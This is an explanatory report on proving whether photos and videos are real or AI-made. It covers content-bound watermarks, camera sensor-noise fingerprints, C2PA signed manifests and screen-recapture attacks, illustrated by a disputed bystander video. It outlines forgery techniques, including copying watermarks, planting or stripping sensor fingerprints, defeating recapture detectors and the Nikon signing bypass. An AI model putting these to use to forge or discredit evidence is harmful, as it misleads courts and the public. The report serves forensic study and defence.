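Other proposals tie existing watermarks to the content of the picture. *SemBind* uses a trained network to scramble the mark according to what the picture shows. The method cut the detection rate for reprompted forgeries by more than 40% with every watermark it was added to. It barely changed Tree-Ring's detection rate after ordinary edits such as compression and resizing (99.7% without SemBind, 99.2% with it). *Beyond Detection* reports that adding content information to Gaussian Shading pushed the forger's share of correct message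 bits towards 50%. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) describes hiding a user's identity together with a *perceptual hash*, a short code that changes little when someone compresses or resizes the picture.

### CSGuard and its secret matrix

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, try to stop the forger from recovering the noise in the first place. As a diffusion model works, it repeatedly estimates the finished picture as a grid of numbers, *z*. During the last 40% of the steps, CSGuard corrects each estimate:

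z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y)

*A* is a secret matrix that condenses the grid into a shorter list of numbers, and A⁺ is its approximate inverse. The list *y* comes from the picture's own grid at the step where the corrections begin. The formula changes *z* as little as possible while keeping its condensed version equal to *y*. The provider repeats this correction when it runs the picture backwards to look for the mark. A forger without the matrix follows a slightly different path and gets a poorer estimate of the noise.

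When the forger used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the provider used SDXL, CSGuard's detector accepted 28% of reprompted forgeries, compared with 100% for Gaussian Shading, on which CSGuard is built. CSGuard's detector accepted 94% when both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 88% when the provider used the closely related version 1.5. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in other semantic watermarks.

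These rates are imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test used 32 forgeries. If so, the true rate behind the 28% could plausibly be from about 15% to 45%.

CSGuard also accepted none of the forgeries made with WMCopier, the attack that had fooled Amazon's detector. Lai and colleagues did not report how Gaussian Shading alone performs against WMCopier, so it is unclear how much the matrix contributed.

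CSGuard's watermark is only loosely content-dependent. Its detector recomputes *y* from the picture it receives, so it doesn't check whether the scene is the one the provider generated. A forger who recovers the noise well enough can attach the mark to any picture.

### Loose summaries and strict ones

The summary has to stay the same when a website compresses a picture and change when someone replaces a face. No known summary does both reliably. One loose enough to survive compression may also match a forger's near-copy, while a strict one causes genuine marks to fail in normal use.

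Zhou and colleagues faced this problem in deciding how long the description should be. A description that named only the main object could fit many other pictures, but a more detailed one needed a denser QR code, which was harder to read after ordinary edits.

In IRIS, the detector evens out the brightness, blurs the picture and compresses it heavily before computing the code, so that copies of different quality look alike. With these steps, 98% of pictures still gave a usable code after compression at JPEG quality 20, compared with 51% without them.

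The tolerance also determines which other pictures pass. Feng and colleagues measured the angle by which a change shifted a picture in the space of a model that represents images by their meaning. The detector accepted half the pictures at a shift of about 23°, while two unrelated generated pictures are about 49° apart. Allowing one more wrong bit in the code would widen the accepted range by about 4°.

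A strong change in brightness moves the code much as a change of subject does, so IRIS could not tolerate more brightening without also accepting more forgeries. Forgers can also paste part of another photo into a marked picture. When such a patch replaced 10% of the picture, IRIS rejected more than half of the results, while the other semantic watermarks it was compared with accepted nearly all. An official who pasted the cash scene into a marked picture of an office might still succeed on a second or third attempt.

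| Scheme | What the mark depends on | Forgeries accepted | After ordinary editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, Arabi and colleagues | Caption of a trial picture | Reprompting: 7% or 70%, depending on the threshold; same subject with changed details: 81% | Average AUROC of 0.896 across six kinds of edit, including heavy cropping and compression |
| MetaSeal, Zhou and colleagues | Signed caption | None in the examples shown; no rate given | Readable only above JPEG quality 84 |
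| CSGuard, Lai and colleagues | Secret matrix | Reprompting: 28%; 88–94% if the forger's model is closely related | About 80% of edited pictures still detected |
| IRIS, Feng and colleagues | Code computed from the picture | Reprompting: 1%; real photos altered to carry the mark: 1% | 96% detected at JPEG quality 30; over 90% after moderate cropping |

The columns are not strictly comparable because CSGuard's threshold was far stricter than the others. It was set to accept one unmarked picture in ten billion, compared with one in a hundred for IRIS.

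A strict summary is safer for the bystander, since at worst it lets some AI pictures lose their marks. A company that runs a detector to catch AI pictures has an incentive to use a looser one.

### Detecting a forgery after the mark has passed

A provider can also run a second test on pictures that pass the first. Lai and colleagues added one to CSGuard, similar to the noise comparison of Lee and colleagues. This second test classified every picture correctly when the forger's model had a different design from the provider's. When the models were the same or closely related, which is where the first test fails most, the second was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

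SEAL's second test looks for edited areas. Each patch of noise has only 128 possible versions, so the provider can try them all, and a patch that matches none has probably been altered. When Arabi and colleagues pasted a cat onto marked pictures, SEAL's basic test detected the edit barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.551). Adding the patch test raised the AUROC to 0.982. The patch test could expose a cash scene pasted into a marked office, as long as the checker runs it and publishes the result.

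*Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (Qiu, Fang and Chang, 2026) goes further and recovers the picture from which the forger took the mark. The provider hides a message in the starting noise, made up of the compressed prompt, the random seed and a 64-bit authentication code computed with a secret key. A checker who reads this message can regenerate the original picture exactly and compare it with the disputed one.

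After reprompting, the checker could still read the full message in 89% to 99% of cases. With most watermarks, this durability would help the forger, but here it leads the checker back to the forger's source. If someone copied such a mark onto the bystander's frame, the checker would see an AI picture of a different scene. Even if the two scenes looked very similar, the faces or the furniture would probably differ.

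Without the secret key, a forger allowed 17 million attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of inventing a valid message. The forger could still copy an existing mark, so the final comparison has to catch copied marks. Qiu and colleagues leave that comparison to whoever uses the system and report no error rates for it.

The method requires the provider to keep every old model and its exact settings, and anyone who can recover the picture can also read the customer's prompt. After edits by OpenAI's GPT Image, the checker could read the full message in only 64% to 76% of cases.

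### Several keys

A forger who collects many marked pictures might learn how the marks relate to the scenes. Arabi and colleagues suggest that a provider could make this harder by using several secret keys, though the detector would then have to try each one. This adds little computation for SEAL, because the detector runs the picture backwards through the model only once and then compares the result with the noise for each key.

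CSGuard gives every customer a separate matrix, which makes the search for a matching customer much slower. The matrix affects each step of the backward run, so the detector has to repeat the whole run for each customer. Feng and colleagues timed a similar detector at about 1.2 seconds per picture. At that speed, checking one picture against a million customers would take about two weeks on one graphics card.

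Trying more keys produces more accidental matches, as with separate customer messages, and so needs a stricter threshold. Extra keys don't stop simple copying either, because a copied mark still matches the key the provider used to make it.

### Attackers the tests left out

In most of these tests, the forger copies a mark from one picture onto an unrelated one. But someone trying to discredit a particular photo can choose a source picture that resembles it. The official could ask the provider's generator for a man handing over an envelope in an office, repeat the request until a result closely resembles the bystander's frame, and copy the mark from that. A mark tied to a caption would probably still match, and one tied to a stricter summary might too.

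This attack remains largely untested. Arabi and colleagues say that a forger who matched the meaning of the two pictures might do better, but leave the question to later research. Feng and colleagues propose that the standard measure of security for such marks should be how hard it is to find a different picture that the system accepts, but they have not measured this for IRIS. Fairoze and colleagues easily fooled the models that compare pictures, so the forger may not even need a natural lookalike.

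The tests also assume that the forger has little or no access to the detector. The forger in the IRIS study never sees a score or a verdict, so the study leaves out forgers who can use a public checking tool like Google's. Qiu and colleagues let their forger query a service that answers only yes or no, but their security bound applies to invented messages and doesn't cover searching for a photo that passes.

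None of these studies tests what happens when someone runs a real photo through the provider's own editing tool. Qiu and colleagues tested edits, but to pictures that already carried a mark. Binding the mark to the content would not help, because the tool would compute the summary from the edited copy, and the two would match. Regenerating the original would also fail, because a prompt and a seed are not enough to rebuild a picture that began as an upload.

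No large provider is publicly known to tie its watermark to the image's content. Cao and colleagues describe Google as embedding hidden identifiers during generation, Meta as combining visible and invisible marks, and OpenAI, before it adopted SynthID, as relying on metadata. Amazon's unexplained 2025 update could include some form of binding. Providers have a commercial reason to hesitate over binding, because customers and regulators notice when a screenshot removes a mark but may never learn that one was forged.

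## Camera sensor noise as evidence of a real photograph

Watermark defences depend on the companies that run image generators. The bystander may have evidence that doesn't depend on them. A phone's sensor leaves its own pattern in the photos it takes, whereas a picture made entirely by a generator never passed through a sensor.

### How a sensor marks its photos

Forensic examiners describe each pixel of a photo with this formula:

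I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

I is the value the camera records, and I₀ is the value a perfect sensor would record. K is the sensor noise fingerprint, the fraction by which each pixel overreacts or underreacts to light. Θ covers all other noise, much of which changes from one photo to the next. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive adds 2 levels to a bright value of 200 but half a level to a dark value of 50. The fingerprint is therefore weak in shadows, and it is absent from completely dark or overexposed pictures (Kirchner, 2022, *Sensor Fingerprints*).

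To estimate K, an examiner takes several photos from one camera and runs each through a filter that removes noise. Subtracting the filtered photo from the original leaves the *noise residual*, W, which contains the fingerprint, random noise and scraps of the scene that the filter missed. The examiner then combines the photos, pixel by pixel:

K̂ = ΣWI / ΣI²

K̂ is the estimate of K, and the sums run over all the photos. Suppose a pixel has values of 200, 100 and 50 in three photos, with residuals of 3, 0 and 1. Taken separately, the photos suggest that the pixel is 1.5%, 0% and 2% too sensitive. The formula combines them into one estimate of 650/52,500, or about 1.2%. It gives more weight to bright photos, where the fingerprint is stronger.

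Photos of something evenly bright, such as a clear sky, work best, and a few are usually enough. The examiner also filters out regular patterns that many cameras share, including those left by JPEG compression.

### Reading a match and a non-match

To test a disputed picture, the examiner extracts its noise residual and compares it with the pattern the camera should have left, which is K̂ multiplied by the picture's brightness. Software repeats the comparison with one pattern shifted against the other. If the camera took the picture, the correlation jumps at the one position where the pixels line up. The *peak-to-correlation energy* (PCE) measures the size of the jump:

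PCE = (correlation at the peak)² / (average squared correlation at other positions)

Examiners commonly treat a PCE above 60 as a match. At a PCE of 60, the peak is about eight times as high as a typical correlation elsewhere. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traces the threshold to a 2009 test on over a million images from 6,896 cameras. Kirchner reports that the test matched 97.62% of the photos to the right camera, with about 2.4 false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

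One of Kirchner's examples is a 2,000×2,000-pixel photo with a PCE of 5,617. Its peak is 75 times the typical correlation, which chance cannot plausibly explain. Another version of the photo has a PCE of 32. That is close to the mid-twenties that a search through four million positions would produce by chance, so an examiner would report no match. Both versions came from the same camera, but researchers had removed the fingerprint from the second to show that it was possible.

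### What a match can establish

A high PCE is evidence that a particular camera took the picture, which makes it hard to argue that AI generated it. A low PCE is inconclusive, because a different camera or heavy processing would explain it as well as AI would.

The bystander needs the phone or other photos taken with it to get a match, as Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan explain in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*. If the official's allies have taken the phone, photos that the bystander backed up or sent to friends could serve instead. The evidence also identifies the photographer, so the people who photographed blood on the pavements of Shiraz could not have used it without linking themselves to the pictures.

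The pixels must also line up with the sensor. An examiner can correct for cropping fairly easily, and can search for the right scale if the picture was resized. Video is harder because electronic stabilisation shifts the frames by gradually changing amounts, which the examiner has to undo. Most of the results below come from still photos, so they may overstate how well the method would work on the bystander's video.

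If the official accepts that the office is real but claims that AI added the envelope, the examiner can run the test on small windows of the picture, often 64×64 pixels, and look for areas where the fingerprint is missing. Some areas of a genuine photo also correlate poorly with the fingerprint, so the software predicts how strong the fingerprint should be in each window and flags its absence only where it should be clear. An envelope that takes up little of the frame may be too small for a reliable answer.

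Even a match across the whole frame can't rule out that somebody used the camera to photograph an AI picture on a screen.

### Removing the fingerprint

Researchers have worked on removing sensor fingerprints partly to protect journalists and whistleblowers. One method uses an estimate of the fingerprint to cancel it. Another needs no knowledge of the camera and replaces small patches of the photo with similar patches from elsewhere in it. The second method reduced the PCE in Kirchner's example from 5,617 to 32. The altered photo had a PSNR of 38.3 dB, so its pixel values typically differed from the original's by about 3 levels out of 255. If someone publishes several photos from one camera treated this way, an examiner can partly recover their link to the camera by combining them.

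The official's allies could treat a copy of the bystander's frame in the same way, but this would only remove evidence of a camera, whereas laundering can also add evidence of AI. Mandelli and colleagues found that laundering weakened the traces of a camera model, which left open what happens to the fingerprint of an individual sensor. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) argue that an autoencoder discards sensor noise because its compact grid has no room for detail that adds nothing to the scene.

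They tested this with *inpainting*, in which a model fills in one area of a photo but passes the whole photo through its autoencoder. Inpainting destroyed the correlation with the sensor fingerprint, even outside the filled-in area. They don't report PCE scores for this test, so it is unclear whether a faint trace would remain in a large photo. In a separate experiment, they passed real photos through the autoencoder without generating new content, and one classifier flagged 91% of them as fake. A laundered copy can therefore fail the camera test and also be flagged as AI-made.

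Light AI editing does not always have this effect. When Nebioglu and colleagues pasted the original pixels back around the inpainted area, the fingerprint in that surrounding area returned exactly. They found that some common tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, produce similar results without this extra step. If the official's allies used such a tool to brighten a lamp in the bystander's frame, most of the frame should still match the phone. The same would be true if they had used it to add an envelope, so the examiner would need to test the area with the envelope separately.

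Ordinary compression does less damage. Kirchner reports that fingerprints survive common JPEG compression and resizing, but that strong compression and low resolution remain a problem, especially for pictures shared on social networks. Compression mainly removes fine detail, which contains a large part of the fingerprint.

### Modern phones

The 2009 test used cameras that did much less processing than current phones. A phone may take several exposures in quick succession, align them and merge them into one picture. Different parts of the merged picture may have shifted by different amounts, so no single alignment fits the whole frame. Kirchner notes that identification can fail on such pictures unless the examiner corrects for these shifts.

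Processing can also create false matches, because phones will seem to share a fingerprint if their software adds the same pattern to every photo. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) found high false-alarm rates on recent devices but could not attribute them to particular models, software or scenes. Later work identified some of the sources. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* traced false matches to diagonal patterns in Samsung photos and found that raw images, which skip most of the processing, avoid them. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) is about the artificial noise that Apple's portrait mode adds.

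Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*. They collected 1,200 photos from 30 phones, using 20 per phone to estimate its fingerprint and 20 to test it. They compared each phone only with others of the same model and software version, the hardest case. The usual threshold of 60 could not separate right from wrong matches, so they chose a threshold for each group that would accept 5% of wrong matches.

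| Phone | PCE needed | True matches found, standard test | True matches found, adjusted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL | 2,051–2,652 | 51–53% | 60–78% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra | 719–1,802 | 30–52% | 44–70% |
| Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max | 213–1,527 | 11–33% | 78–94% |

The ranges cover different models or software versions. On iPhones running iOS 26.1, the standard test failed to match 89% of photos to the phone that took them, while it correctly rejected 95% of photos from other phones. A non-match on such a phone is therefore almost no evidence that another camera took the photo, because it occurs nearly as often when the phone did take it.

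The adjusted test takes a photo's score against one phone and subtracts its average score against other phones of the same model. Suppose a photo scores 300 against the bystander's iPhone and 240, 250 and 260 against three others. All four scores are above the usual threshold of 60, so all four phones would count as matches. Subtracting the others' average of 250 leaves 50 for the bystander's phone. For the iPhones running iOS 26.2, a difference of 30 was enough to keep false matches to 5%.

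These results suggest that the individual fingerprint survives phone processing beneath a stronger shared pattern. But Loison and colleagues had at most six phones in each group, and they acknowledge that a 5% false match rate is too high for forensic work. Their method also assumes that one of the phones compared took the picture. The official claims that no phone did, so the method can't yet settle the bystander's case.

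### AI pictures that match a phone

Confusing two phones of the same model matters less if the only question is whether AI made the picture. A match with the wrong iPhone would still suggest that an iPhone took the picture, as long as AI pictures never match phones.

*Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) tested this by comparing the sensor-noise fingerprints of 22 smartphones with 51 pictures from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4. None of the pictures had been altered to imitate a camera. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) was above 60 in every comparison with a ChatGPT picture and in 61% of those with a Firefly picture. A PCE just above 60 would therefore not have been evidence that a phone took one of these pictures.

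The false matches depended on an anomaly in the corner of the AI pictures. When Klier and Baier used only the central 512×512 pixels of each picture, none of the AI pictures matched any phone. Cropping is a simple precaution, but examiners have to know to do it. The study was small and used older phones, so other generators and newer phones might behave differently.

The same confusion can lead an examiner to attribute a real photo to AI. Examiners can estimate a generator's fingerprint in much the same way as a camera's, and when Klier and Baier compared real phone photos with the fingerprints of the two generators, some scored above the usual threshold of 60. Images that did come from the generators scored far higher, with medians above 60,000 for Firefly and 500,000 for ChatGPT, as long as they had the same resolution as the images used to estimate the fingerprint. A much higher threshold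 would therefore help when testing for a generator, but it would reject most genuine matches when testing for a phone.

### Planting a camera's fingerprint

A fingerprint is a pattern, so a forger can copy it. Kirchner traces the distinction between removing and copying a fingerprint to early work, including a 2007 paper by Gloe and co-authors. In a *fingerprint-copy attack*, a forger estimates a camera's fingerprint from photos its owner has posted online and adds it to another picture, scaled by brightness as it would be in a real sensor. The usual purpose is to frame the camera's owner. But if people know that a fake can carry a real phone's fingerprint, a match also becomes less convincing as evidence that a real photo is genuine.

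Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, measured how much the attack changes a picture. In 100 trials with simulated cameras, the forger copied the target camera's fingerprint from ten of its photos. Adding that fingerprint to an unrelated picture raised its PCE from about 0 to 60, with an average PSNR of 59.2 dB, a change far too small to see. Real photos are messier than simulated ones, so an actual forger might need to make larger changes.

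In 2011, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen introduced a defence called the *triangle test*, which relies on traces of the scene that remain in noise residuals. If a forger estimated the camera's fingerprint from one of the owner's photos, faint traces of that photo's scene end up in the forgery. The examiner compares the owner's photo and the disputed picture with the camera's fingerprint, and predicts how similar their residuals should be if the fingerprint is all they share. If the residuals are more similar than that, the forger probably used that photo.

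Geradts used a variant that multiplies the correlations between the disputed picture and pairs of the owner's photos. It separated forgeries from innocent pictures with an AUROC of 0.999. Geradts warns against a fixed threshold, because one that seemed reasonable flagged 13% of the innocent pictures as forgeries. A threshold chosen from pictures taken with unrelated cameras caught every forgery and flagged 5% of the innocent pictures.

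The innocent pictures in this experiment all came from a different camera, but the bystander needs the test to clear a genuine photo from the same phone as the owner's other photos. Such a photo shares a real fingerprint with the others, which would also raise the correlations in Geradts's variant, so that variant might wrongly flag it as a forgery. The original triangle test avoids this problem in principle by allowing for the shared fingerprint.

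Forgers can also weaken the triangle test by building the planted fingerprint block by block from random parts of the stolen photos, as Li, Luo and colleagues showed in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2017). In tests on 2,900 images from four cameras, their forgeries fooled camera identification and made the triangle test much less effective. Using many stolen photos also helps the forger, because each one leaves a fainter remnant. An examiner can respond with a pooled version of the test, which checks a set of the owner's photos together. *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack* (Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi, 2018) improves the pooled test by giving different weights to photos that resemble the disputed picture more than expected and to those that resemble it less, since only excess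 similarity points to a forgery. The gain was clearest when the forger had used many photos and the disputed picture was small.

Another defence relies on the fine detail that compression removes from a camera's fingerprint. If the forger has only compressed photos from the internet, the copied fingerprint lacks this detail, and an examiner can look for it in an uncompressed picture. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) examines this approach. Kirchner knew of no practical way for a forger to recover the missing detail when the public photos had a JPEG quality of about 85. The defence doesn't help when the disputed picture has itself undergone lossy compression, as most pictures in public disputes have.

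Neural networks may make forgeries harder to detect. In *SpoC*, Cozzolino et al. trained a network to insert the traces of a camera model into AI-generated pictures, which then fooled both camera identifiers and detectors of synthetic images. These traces identify only the camera model, not the individual camera. Geradts cites 2025 work that extends fingerprint transfer to AI-generated images, and considers detecting such learned forgeries an open problem.

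How much planted fingerprints weaken the bystander's evidence depends on how common they are. With the 2009 error rates, a photo is about 41,000 times more likely to match if the camera took it than if it did not. If one in 100 AI pictures passed off as coming from a given phone carried a planted fingerprint, that ratio would fall to about 97. A match would still be strong evidence, but its strength would depend mainly on how often fingerprints are planted rather than on the rate of accidental matches.

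The official could also accuse the bystander of planting the fingerprint. The phone's owner can take as many ideal photos as needed to estimate the fingerprint, then delete them so the triangle test has nothing to compare. Many phones also give the owner access to uncompressed photos, so the missing-detail test would not be conclusive either. The bystander needs other evidence, such as a second photographer's pictures of the same scene, or a digital signature that the phone added at capture using a key the owner can't extract.

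## Signed records from cameras and editing tools

A sensor fingerprint links a recording to a camera, while a signature made at capture links the camera to one exact file. The bystander's phone may be able to sign its recording this way, but the AI tool that the official's allies use on their copy can also sign the file it produces.

### How a manifest works

Suppose the bystander's phone supports Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out how a device builds a manifest:

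1. The phone writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model. It can also include a thumbnail.
2. It computes a *cryptographic hash* of the video, a short code that comes out completely different if even one bit of the file changes. This hash becomes another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a *claim*.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a *certificate*, in which an issuing authority vouches for whoever holds the key.
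5. If possible, it obtains a time-stamp from an outside service, which proves that the signature existed by then.

To check the video, software uses the public key in the certificate to test the signature. It then traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's *trust list* and recomputes the hashes. If somebody has changed a pixel or an assertion, a hash no longer matches.

The signer does not vouch for everything in the file. Text that a person typed goes into a separate list, which the signer passes on without vouching for it. The hash may cover a GPS location in the video's ordinary metadata, so nobody can change the location unnoticed, but the signer vouches for it only by repeating it in an assertion of its own. A bystander who wants to prove where the cash changed hands may therefore have less evidence than the signed file appears to provide.

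When somebody edits a signed file in a tool that supports the standard, the tool records the original as an *ingredient*. It checks the original's manifest, copies it into the new file and notes the result of the check. Later readers have to rely on that note, as C2PA explains in its guide for non-specialists, because the new file usually doesn't contain the original's data, which they would need to repeat the check.

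### Finding a stripped record

A screenshot has no manifest, and some social media sites remove manifests from uploads. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the manifest online and use the picture to find it. An invisible watermark in the picture can carry an identifier for the copy, or a service can compute a perceptual hash of the picture and search its database for a similar hash.

Neither pointer is as reliable as the cryptographic hash, because different pictures can share a perceptual hash and a forger can copy a watermark. C2PA therefore forbids using either in place of the cryptographic hash, which the checker compares with the file after retrieving the manifest. The hash calculation can skip the part of the file that holds the manifest, so a copy that has lost only its manifest can still match, but one that a platform has compressed will not.

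The bystander benefits only if somebody stored the phone's manifest in a database that the checker can search. Young and colleagues describe a shared database for photographers' manifests as a future possibility. Without one, the only copy may be in the file on the phone.

### A truthful record that misleads

Young and colleagues work through a scenario they call "Authentic Faked as AI". In the official's case, an ally uploads a frame of the bystander's video to an AI editor and has it brighten a lamp. The editor adds a watermark and signs a manifest recording that AI modified part of the picture. Like the mark that Google Photos adds, this record is true but easy to misread.

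A crude checker detects the watermark and reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified. A better one uses the watermark to find the manifest, then shows a thumbnail of the frame before the edit and outlines the lamp. Viewers can see that the official, the contractor and the envelope were in the picture before the ally edited it.

The thumbnail matters more than the outline. If the ally asks the tool to redraw the envelope instead of the lamp, the outline surrounds the one object in dispute, which helps the official. Only the thumbnail shows that an envelope was there before the edit, and it may be too small to show much detail.

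The ally can also strip the phone's manifest before uploading the frame, so the editing tool records an ingredient of unknown origin. Viewers learn that an earlier picture existed, but the official can claim that AI made that one too. To rebut this, the bystander must produce the signed original.

These displays are a proposal, and Young and colleagues left testing how viewers respond to them for future work. Platforms currently differ widely in what they show. In the study's examples, LinkedIn automatically displayed a test picture's credentials, while the AI labels on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube appeared because the uploader had switched on a setting. An uploader could presumably do the same to discredit a real video.

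A manifest can also be false. Someone can discard the phone's record and sign a new one that labels the picture as AI-generated. Young and colleagues expect some real pictures to carry such records as more software signs files on people's own computers, where owners can alter the programs. The signature would be valid, so a reader would have to check who signed the record and whether there is reason to trust them.

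### Sixty combinations of results

Young and colleagues also asked which results a checking tool should show the public. They considered pictures with a C2PA manifest, a watermark and a perceptual hash, all linked to a database of stored manifests. The manifest check has three possible outcomes and the other two checks have five each, because a mark may be missing, point to the wrong record, or be unreadable due to a fault. Not every combination can occur, and they listed 60 that could result from attacks or errors.

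They had high confidence in 20 of these, which cover only two situations:

- The file has a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and the hash in it matches the file.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

The table sorts all 60 combinations by the confidence the researchers assigned. Sixteen belong to the situation with a valid manifest and four to the one with a watermark. The perceptual hash never determines whether a combination belongs to either situation.

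| Confidence | Combinations | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | A manifest, attached or recovered through the watermark, matches the file exactly |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a manifest, but the file doesn't match it |
| Lowest | 18 | The watermark leads to no manifest, but the perceptual hash matches a stored picture |
| None | 12 | Neither the watermark nor the perceptual hash leads to a record |

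Their advice to public tools is to display only results in the first row.

This rule would work well against watermark forgery. If someone copied a mark from an AI picture onto the bystander's frame, the mark would lead to the AI picture's manifest. The hash in that manifest wouldn't match the frame, so the public would see no verdict. Any checker could apply the rule, as long as the watermark carries an identifier and the provider keeps the manifests.

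The rule does nothing about the brightened lamp. The ally's copy has a valid manifest that matches the file, so it belongs to the high-confidence group, and viewers could be misled unless the tool displays the edit properly. The rule also hides useful evidence, because an AI fake that a platform has compressed no longer matches its manifest, and the public would see no provenance information for it.

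The study counts types of outcome, not how often each occurs, so the figure of 20 out of 60 doesn't mean that a third of pictures would get a reliable answer. Young and colleagues acknowledge that most files today have no record. They also assume that a company generated and signed the picture on its own secure servers, which is not how a phone works. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and the study defines high confidence in a way that only a C2PA hash can satisfy. That definition is defensible, because no other method in the study can show that a file is an exact copy, but it leaves out other good evidence, such as a second photographer's pictures.

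### What signing at capture can prove

If the phone signed the video when it was recorded, the bystander can answer the official with an original that anyone can check. Suppose an outside timestamp dates the signature to Tuesday afternoon, and the AI editor signed the doctored frame on Wednesday. The official then can't claim that the AI version came first and that the bystander cleaned it up. Detector results on the doctored frame no longer matter, because that frame is a later copy.

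The time-stamp also keeps the evidence usable. Without one, a manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it, which could happen before a trial. A phone with no connection may not be able to reach a time-stamping service. The specification allows people to add a time-stamp later, but this proves only that the signature existed by that later date. The official's allies could use the delay to claim that their version is older.

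The bystander also has to keep the file exactly as the phone saved it. Trimming the video in an app that doesn't support the standard breaks the match, and sending it through a messaging service may remove the manifest. Sharing a copy and keeping the original avoids both problems.

Signing can't help in several situations that are common in disputes:

- **The record is gone.** If nobody kept the signed file or stored its manifest, a stripped copy looks like any other unsigned video.
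- **The camera never signed.** The bystander can sign an old file later, but this shows only who vouches for it and that it existed by then, not that a camera recorded it.
- **Only the attacker's copy circulates.** If the allies took the phone, the one record left may be the editor's, which truthfully reports the use of AI.

Few cameras sign what they record. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and professional or high-end cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon among recent releases that do. Canon (2026) began introducing a system for news organisations in May 2026, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It issues certificates, applies trusted time-stamps and checks a picture's history, but it works with only two camera models, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II. Staff photographers will get this protection long before most bystanders who film something important.

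### Photographing a fake on a screen

A camera that signs its photos will sign a photo of whatever is in front of the lens, including a screen. *Chimera* (Park, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a forger could use this to get signed photos of fake pictures. It assumes that the forger can't steal the camera's key or alter a photo after the camera takes it.

A defender could also check a signed photo with a deepfake detector, which looks for traces of AI, and a *recapture detector*, which looks for signs that the camera photographed a screen. One such sign is a moiré pattern, the coloured ripples that can appear when the grid of the screen overlaps with the grid of the camera's sensor. Chimera reduces such signs in advance. One neural network learns how a particular camera and screen distort a picture, and another changes the fake so that the distortion roughly cancels out.

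The researchers tested this with an iPhone 12 and a MacBook screen. The table shows how often three recapture detectors classified pictures correctly.

| Picture | TwoB_DCT | TwoB_DWT | MoireDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photo, not taken from a screen | 82.7% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| Fake photographed from a screen | 96.3% | 95.2% | 81.0% |
| Fake prepared with Chimera, then photographed from a screen | 47.2% | 28.3% | 4.5% |

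Getting past both kinds of detector was harder. Fewer than 1% of ordinary re-photographed fakes did so, compared with about 14% of those prepared with Chimera in the most successful test. A forger who needs only one picture can keep trying, so a 14% success rate is a problem.

The researchers assumed the photos would be signed and tested only the detectors, so the experiment produced no signed photos. The fakes showed cats, horses and churches, and came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator. The forger also has to photograph at least several hundred pictures to train the networks for each combination of camera and screen. Even with these limits, a valid signature can't show whether the scene was real.

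The official can use that point against a genuine video by claiming that the bystander filmed a screen. The recapture detectors would sometimes support the claim, because they misclassified 8% to 17% of the real photos as pictures of screens.

Re-photographing a real picture can also make it look AI-made. The deepfake detector FatFormer classified every real photo in the test correctly, but it labeled 24% of them fake after the researchers photographed them from a MacBook screen, and 11% after they photographed them from a separate monitor. The researchers weren't trying to mislead the detector, and a shop worker who uses a phone to film security footage playing on a monitor could cause the same error. The other detector, UnivDetect, labeled only about 1% or fewer of the re-photographed pictures fake, but it also missed most of the actual fakes.

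Park and colleagues think cameras that measure depth could solve the problem by distinguishing a flat screen from a real office, but they did not test this. A phone with several lenses or a laser sensor could in principle record depth along with the video, which would help the bystander rebut the claim about the screen.

### When a camera maker withdraws its certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6 III camera through a software update. Nikon presented it as a way to protect people in the imaging industry from harm caused by falsified pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it within about a week.

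The fault was in a mode that combines several exposures into one picture. The camera accepted an image from elsewhere as one of the exposures and signed the result as its own. Horshack first used this to sign a picture taken with another camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got the Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Unlike the forgers in the Chimera study, he did not need to photograph a screen, so the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the fake.

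The cryptography worked as designed, and Horshack did not need to extract the camera's key. The failure was in the implementation, which the C2PA specification does not define (C2PA, 2025).

Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued. It told customers that their pictures' credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Under C2PA's rules, a picture's credentials can stay valid if a trusted time-stamp predates the revocation, but Nikon's notice made no such exception. Photographers who had signed only genuine pictures lost their proof, as Horshack did. If one of those pictures had shown the official taking cash, he could have cited Nikon's statement against it.

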